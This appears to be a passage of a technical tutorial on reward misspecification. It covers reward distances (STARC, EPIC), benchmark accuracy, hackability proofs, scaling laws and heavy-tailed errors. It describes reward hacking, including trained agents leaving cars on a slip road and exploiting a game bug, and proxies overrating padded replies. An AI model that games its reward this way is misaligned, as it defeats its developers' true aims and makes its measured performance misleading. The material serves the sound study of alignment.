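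The distance between two sets of reward numbers doesn't reliably show whether they rank policies the same way. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the ranking, while multiplying every reward by 0.001 or by −0.001 gives nearly equal numbers but opposite rankings. Their measure, standardised reward comparison (STARC), removes differences that don't affect the ranking before calculating the distance.

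1. Replace each reward with the action's *advantage*, which is how much more the action earns, counting later rewards, than some fixed policy earns on average from the same state. This removes potential shaping and redistribution over successor states.
2. Divide by the overall size of the result, which removes the choice of unit.
3. Measure the distance between the two standardised rewards.

In a one-off choice, with random choice as the fixed policy, the advantages are the rewards minus their average. True utility becomes −5.33, 0.67 and 4.67, and dividing these by the square root of the sum of their squares gives −0.75, 0.09 and 0.66. The same steps give −0.63, −0.13 and 0.76 for the convex proxy. The straight-line distance between the two sets of values is 0.27, on a scale where 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies identically and 2 means that they rank them in opposite orders.

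Skalse and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret lies between two constant multiples of this distance. Worst-case regret is the largest loss of true utility an optimiser could cause by moving from one policy to another with at least as high a proxy reward, divided by the range of true utility. In the table, the worst-case regret is always about nine times the distance.

An older measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, ignores differences due to potential shaping or the choice of unit, but not those due to redistribution. It doesn't use the environment's probabilities, so it may suit a reward that developers will reuse in other environments. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with regret, compared with 0.856 for a similar STARC measure. STARC distances can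 be hard to estimate in larger environments. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance for a reward that differed only by potential shaping was about 0.9 instead of the correct 0, although this was still lower than the estimates for rewards that weren't equivalent.

STARC considers every pair of policies, so it suits a learner that might stop at any policy. It is too strict for an exact maximiser choosing among outcomes that are certain, because such a maximiser loses nothing under the convex or concave proxy. It is too lenient for a softmax optimiser in that it removes the reward's unit, and changing the unit has the same effect as changing β.

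The most direct test is to measure regret by training on the proxy and checking how much true utility results. This takes a lot of compute, and a bad result may be due to the training rather than the reward. A good result applies only to the optimiser tested, because a stronger one may find overrated outcomes that it missed.

### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Developers mostly rely on accuracy because it takes little compute to measure. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which require a reward model to pick the one correct reply out of four. Its scores correlated strongly with results in best-of-n sampling, which makes sense because the test is itself a best-of-4 choice. For reinforcement learning, the scores were helpful but less dependable. Results could be much worse when the reward model came from a different model family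 than the model being trained, so picking the top scorer wasn't enough. Razin and colleagues' work on reward variance gives another reason why accuracy alone may not predict training results.

One part of the benchmark does test the gaps between scores. For a prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow", a good reward model scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the correct ones. Malik and colleagues want training to favour correct answers more strongly than it favours any particular colour.

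Accuracy may be a worse guide when people disagree about what they want. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared rankings of reward models on benchmarks of personal preferences with their rankings in use. For its own benchmark, the rank correlation was 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with results from PPO training. For two alternative benchmarks, it was between 0.03 and 0.14. The rankings covered only six models, so even 0.37 could easily be chance. The results are a reason for caution about accuracy, but not strong evidence against it.

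A more basic problem is that a test set covers only the replies in it, while optimisation moves the system towards other replies. Suppose a language model produces one empty but flattering reply once in 10,000 times, and the proxy overrates it by 50. If every other score is right, the average error on random replies is only 0.005. But in a softmax optimiser at β = 0.5, the overrating multiplies the odds of that reply by e²⁵, or about 72 billion, so the optimised model will produce almost nothing else. A proxy with low average error on the starting distribution can therefore still lead to very high regret.

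### Searching harder

An optimiser gets stronger when β rises, when it draws more samples or when training brings it closer to the best policy. The table shows the expected true utility of a softmax optimiser that starts with Poor, Fair and Good equally likely.

| β | Concave proxy | Reversed proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.05 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 7.1 |
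| 4 | 10.0 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 6.0 |

Under the concave proxy, the harm from the cardinal error fades as β grows. Under the reversed proxy, true utility rises at first and then falls most of the way back. Weak optimisation mainly makes Poor less likely, which helps because both proxies correctly rank Poor last. Once Poor is rare, stronger optimisation under the reversed proxy mainly replaces Good with Fair, because that proxy ranks Fair higher. Early improvement is therefore no evidence that a proxy ranks the top options correctly.

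If a proxy ranks every reply correctly, best-of-n returns the draw with the highest true utility, so increasing n can't lower expected true utility. A fall in expected true utility as n grows therefore means that the proxy ranks some replies in the wrong order.

### Predicting better

Better prediction can turn a gamble into a choice among known outcomes. Suppose the agency's new translation program produces Good translations of half of all documents and Poor ones of the rest, and the agency has a forecast of which it will produce for each document. If the forecast is right with probability a, the chance of Good is a after a favourable forecast and 1 − a after an unfavourable one. An exact maximiser uses the new program when this chance is above Fair's indifference probability, which is 0.6 under true utility, 0.36 under the convex proxy and 0.775 under the concave one.

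| Forecast accuracy | Average regret, convex proxy | Average regret, concave proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 63% | 1.15 | 0.15 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 0 | 0.75 |
| 80% or more | 0 | 0 |

Perfect forecasts make both cardinal errors harmless, but more accurate forecasts don't always reduce the harm. With a useless forecast, the concave proxy happens to lead the agency to the right choice, which is always to keep the old program. At 75% accuracy, the agency should switch programs after a favourable forecast, but the concave proxy leads it to keep the old one.

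Forecasting also can't remove every gamble, because some events are too random to predict and others depend on decisions people haven't made yet. It doesn't help when an optimiser adds up rewards over steps or averages them over prompts, because the sizes of the gaps between rewards then matter even if every outcome is certain.

### Choosing from more actions

A wider choice of actions gives the optimiser more chances to find an outcome that the proxy overrates. It can also make a simplified reward unsafe even when the reward and the set of outcomes stay the same.

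In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the true rewards for cleaning these rooms are 1, 1.5 and 2, but the proxy gives 1 for each. This pair is not hackable, because the proxy only counts rooms, and any two rooms are worth at least 2.5, more than any single room.

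If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the kitchen alone (2 against 1) but is worth less (2.5 against 3). If the robot has time for all three rooms, it cleans them all and the regret is zero. If it only has time for either the kitchen or the other two rooms, it cleans the other two and the regret is 0.5.

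The proxy that was safe for the eight possible sets of rooms becomes hackable once the robot can randomise. A policy that cleans the attic and bedroom with probability 0.6, and otherwise does nothing, scores 1.2 on average and is worth 1.5. Cleaning the kitchen for certain scores only 1 but is worth 2.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. If we allow every randomised policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or, trivially, if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The proof is simplest for policies that toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow either the best policy or the worst.

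1. Suppose the two rewards are unhackable. They then share a best policy and a worst policy.
2. Any other policy ties with the coin toss at some weight under the true reward, and at some weight under the proxy.
3. If those weights differ, a coin weighted halfway between them is better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other. The rewards would then be hackable.
4. So the weights must match for every policy, which means that the two rewards rank all policies identically.

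These weights are indifference probabilities, like Fair's. The result is strict because it counts every possible bad change of policy, even if the loss is tiny and an optimiser is very unlikely to make the change. For any finite set of policies, some unhackable pairs of rewards rank the policies differently, with neither reward giving every policy the same value. But a given true reward has a safe simplification only under certain conditions.

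### Nine proxies under growing pressure

Pan and colleagues tested all three ways an optimiser can become stronger. For each of nine faulty proxies, they trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest being 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest, depending on the task. The larger networks often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of the five cases where this happened, true reward fell abruptly at a certain size. In the traffic simulation, for instance, small networks learned to merge cars onto the motorway with little disruption, but larger ones learned to leave the cars standing on the slip road.

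The same study also varied the optimiser's strength through training time, fineness of control and quality of information. In an Atari game where the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward. In a simulated epidemic, more testing gave the optimiser better information about infections, yet true reward fell slightly. The proxy left out the political cost of restrictions, and better information can't correct that omission.

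Greater strength wasn't always harmful. One proxy rewarded an Atari plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks both flew better and scored more points. Some also found a bug that kept the plane stationary at the start. In most of the nine cases the proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation, so a high correlation across ordinary policies is poor protection against a fall in true reward. The tasks are small and Pan and colleagues designed the errors themselves, so we can't infer from the study how often such falls happen in practice, but it shows that a trend measured on weak optimisers can reverse without much warning.

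### How much optimisation the data can support

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the same rise and fall in language models in 2022. They needed to know the true reward of every reply, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and trained proxy models on its judgements. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the gold reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then declined beyond a certain point. Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data but found no clear law for its effect.

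Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simple model. Each reply's true reward is drawn at random from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a policy may have a KL divergence of at most K from a starting policy that ignores rewards.

1. A standard inequality limits how much a policy can gain by moving a given divergence. For every t > 0, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2.
2. The limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This is the square-root law.
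3. A dataset of M comparisons involves at most 2M replies and carries no information about the others. If a share p of replies suits a given prompt, the gain can't exceed the expected advantage of the best of about 2pM draws, which is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

The gain is therefore limited by the smaller of the divergence and the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. To double it, a developer needs four times the divergence and must raise the number of relevant comparisons to roughly the fourth power. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting K grow in line with ln(pM). If one reply in 100 suits a prompt, 600 comparisons would support a divergence of about 1.8, which is best-of-16, while 300,000 would support about 8, which is best-of-8,000. These figures are rough because p is hard to measure. The formula also gives only a ceiling on the gain and doesn't explain why true reward falls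 after the peak. For true reward to fall, the proxy's top-scoring replies must be worse than those it scores lower.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They sampled 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts and applied two optimisers to them, best-of-n and exponential tilting. Exponential tilting reweights the sampled replies by exp(β × reward), as an ideal softmax optimiser would.

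For the smallest proxy with best-of-n, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. Log M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that peak gold reward grows slowly with M. When random noise reversed about a third of the labels, the fits still explained around 95% of the variation.

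The fits for best-of-n and tilting were always within a percentage point of each other. Best-of-n uses only ranks, while tilting also uses the gaps, so this suggests that misranked replies rather than misjudged gaps set the limit here. But similar fits show only that the peaks grow in a similar way, and their heights may still differ. Tilting is also only a stand-in for reinforcement learning, since it involves no training.

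### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy as true utility plus an error, r = u + e. Whether a KL penalty protects against errors in general depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential exp(−tx) with t > 0, and *light-tailed* if it shrinks at least as fast as one of them.

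The table shows the KL divergence required for an optimiser to raise the average error by 10, either by giving 1% of its replies an error of at least 1,000 or by giving 0.001% of them an error of at least a million.

| Chance that an error exceeds x | 1% of replies above 1,000 | 0.001% of replies above 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/x² (heavy-tailed) | 0.08 | 0.00015 |
| e^−x (light-tailed) | 9.9 | 10 |
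| Normal distribution (light-tailed) | about 5,000 | about 5 million |

With heavy tails, the optimiser can achieve the same increase with almost no divergence by using rarer and larger errors. It can raise the average proxy reward without limit while the divergence approaches zero. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the starting model, so if true utility is light-tailed, average true utility hardly improves. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They don't claim that training always produces such a policy, since many other policies also score highly on the usual objective.

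With light tails, the result can be the opposite. A softmax optimiser multiplies an option's probability by exp(βr), which equals exp(βu) × exp(βe). If the error is independent of true utility, the second factor favours good and bad options equally, so true utility rises exactly as it would without any error. The error only increases the divergence needed to achieve that rise. For example, if u and e both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, then at β = 3 the average true utility rises by 3 and the proxy reward by 6, with a divergence of 9, compared with 4.5 if there were no error. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with independent light-tailed errors and no upper limit on true utility, weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit.

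Heavy-tailed errors cause ordinal failures as well as cardinal ones. An error of 1,000 gives a mediocre reply an enormous score and also ranks it above better replies. Kwa and colleagues consider an optimiser that picks at random from all options scoring above a threshold, much as a quantiliser does. It uses the order of the scores but not the gaps between them. Yet if the errors are independent of true utility and have much heavier tails, the optimiser's average true utility falls back to its starting level as the threshold rises, because an extremely high score is then nearly always due to an extreme error. Capping the reward removes the gain from seeking ever larger errors, but it can't correct the order of the replies.

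Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the scores from two real reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models and 16,000 replies from Llama 7B-chat with the larger one. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the best of these inputs 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03, a very small gain for the divergence of 13.35 it would require.

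This is reassuring about tails but not about errors in general. The measurements cover total scores rather than the errors alone, and in practice errors are probably not independent of true utility. For instance, if the reward overrates long replies and long replies are slightly worse, even small, light-tailed errors can lead a language model to give worse replies.

### A penalty for large changes

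Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL with *Rényi divergence*, which penalises large increases in probability more severely. Its order, α, controls the severity, and at α = 1 it equals KL. Across the two heavy-tailed cases in the last table, the Rényi divergence of order 2 stays at about 4.6, while KL falls from 0.08 to 0.00015. The optimiser can therefore no longer avoid the penalty by switching to rarer and larger errors.

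They prove that under a fixed limit on Rényi divergence, the average proxy reward is bounded for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. For best-of-n, it grows at most like a power of ln n, with a higher power for heavier tails. Neither result guarantees any gain in true utility.

Their experiment changes the gaps between a proxy's scores but not their order. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with GRPO on scores from a small reward model, and used a stronger reward model to stand in for true reward. Before training, they raised the absolute value of each proxy score to a power and kept its sign. With a power of 8, scores of 0.5, 2 and 3 become 0.004, 256 and 6,561, which makes the highest scores far larger than the rest.

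When the stronger model was trained on the stretched scores with a KL penalty, its rating rose and then collapsed as training moved it away from the starting model. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the rating usually rose and levelled off. So a change that preserves the proxy's order can turn a tolerable reward into a harmful one. But the small reward model already misranked some replies, and stretching gave its highest scores far more influence, including any that were wrong. If the original scores had ranked everything correctly, stretching the top would have favoured the best replies to each prompt, as the convex proxy favours Good. Stretching could then have done harm only through gambles or trade-offs between prompts.

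### Resetting the reference

The strength of a KL penalty also depends on which model is used as the reference. Some developers periodically reset the reference to the current model. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues confirm in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that this works like the earlier case of an agent that keeps updating its own reference. If each round reaches its best policy, ten rounds multiply β by ten.

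Resets often helped in training, although going by the table for the reversed proxy, they should make over-optimisation worse. When models summarised Reddit posts and a gold reward model judged the results, resets raised the win rate from 62% to 78% for one small model and from 54% to 70% for another, but made no real difference for a third. Ackermann and colleagues also tried simply weakening the penalty on one model, and none of the weights they tried matched the resets.

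Their explanation is that long training between resets moves the model into a "flat" region, where small changes to its parameters barely affect the proxy reward. Sharp peaks in a proxy often come from errors, so the proxy tends to be more accurate in flat regions. Penalising the size of the gradient, which favours flat regions directly, worked even better in most of their tests. In one test, a small language model judged answers to school mathematics problems. Training against this judge with no penalty cut a model's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and to 67.8% with the gradient penalty. The theory doesn't rule out flat regions where the proxy is wrong. The results show that β alone doesn't describe a trained system's strength, because two procedures with the same ideal end point can lead to very different models.

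### Checking one proxy

Suppose the translation agency wants to optimise an automatic quality score. The score rates Poor, Fair and Good translations at 0, 7.75 and 10, like the concave proxy. It rates a fatal error at −100, although its true utility is −10,000. It also gives 10.5 to a Padded translation, which repeats itself in fluent prose and has a true utility of 5. The checks give the following results.

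1. **Certain outcomes:** look at the available outcome with the highest score. Here it is Padded, so an exact maximiser loses 5. If a filter removes padding, Good comes first and the regret is zero.
2. **Gambles:** compare indifference probabilities, starting with the worst outcome. A program that otherwise produces Good translations should replace a certain Fair only if its risk of a fatal error is below about 1 in 2,500. The score accepts a risk of up to 1 in 49.
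3. **Sums and averages:** compare totals for whole jobs. Two Good translations and a Poor one are worth 20 and three Fair ones 18, but the score gives them 20 and 23.25.
4. **Softmax:** multiply the gaps by β, using the units of the actual score. At β = 0.5, the odds of Good against Fair are 3.1 when they should be 7.4, and Padded is slightly more likely than Good.
5. **Ranks only:** ignore the errors in the scores for Fair and for fatal errors, which no longer affect the choice. Padded still comes first, and a fatal error counts as just one place below Poor.
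6. **A stronger optimiser:** measure true utility at several strengths. If the program's translations are 79% Fair, 20% Good and 1% Padded, best-of-n raises the average from 6.8 at n = 1 to 9.2 at n = 13. The average then falls to 6.8 at n = 100 and 5.0 at n = 1,000.

If the test had stopped at n = 10, the results would have encouraged the agency to draw more samples. Before doing that, the agency should filter out padded translations or correct their scores. It also shouldn't use the score to choose between risky programs until the penalty for a fatal error is about right.
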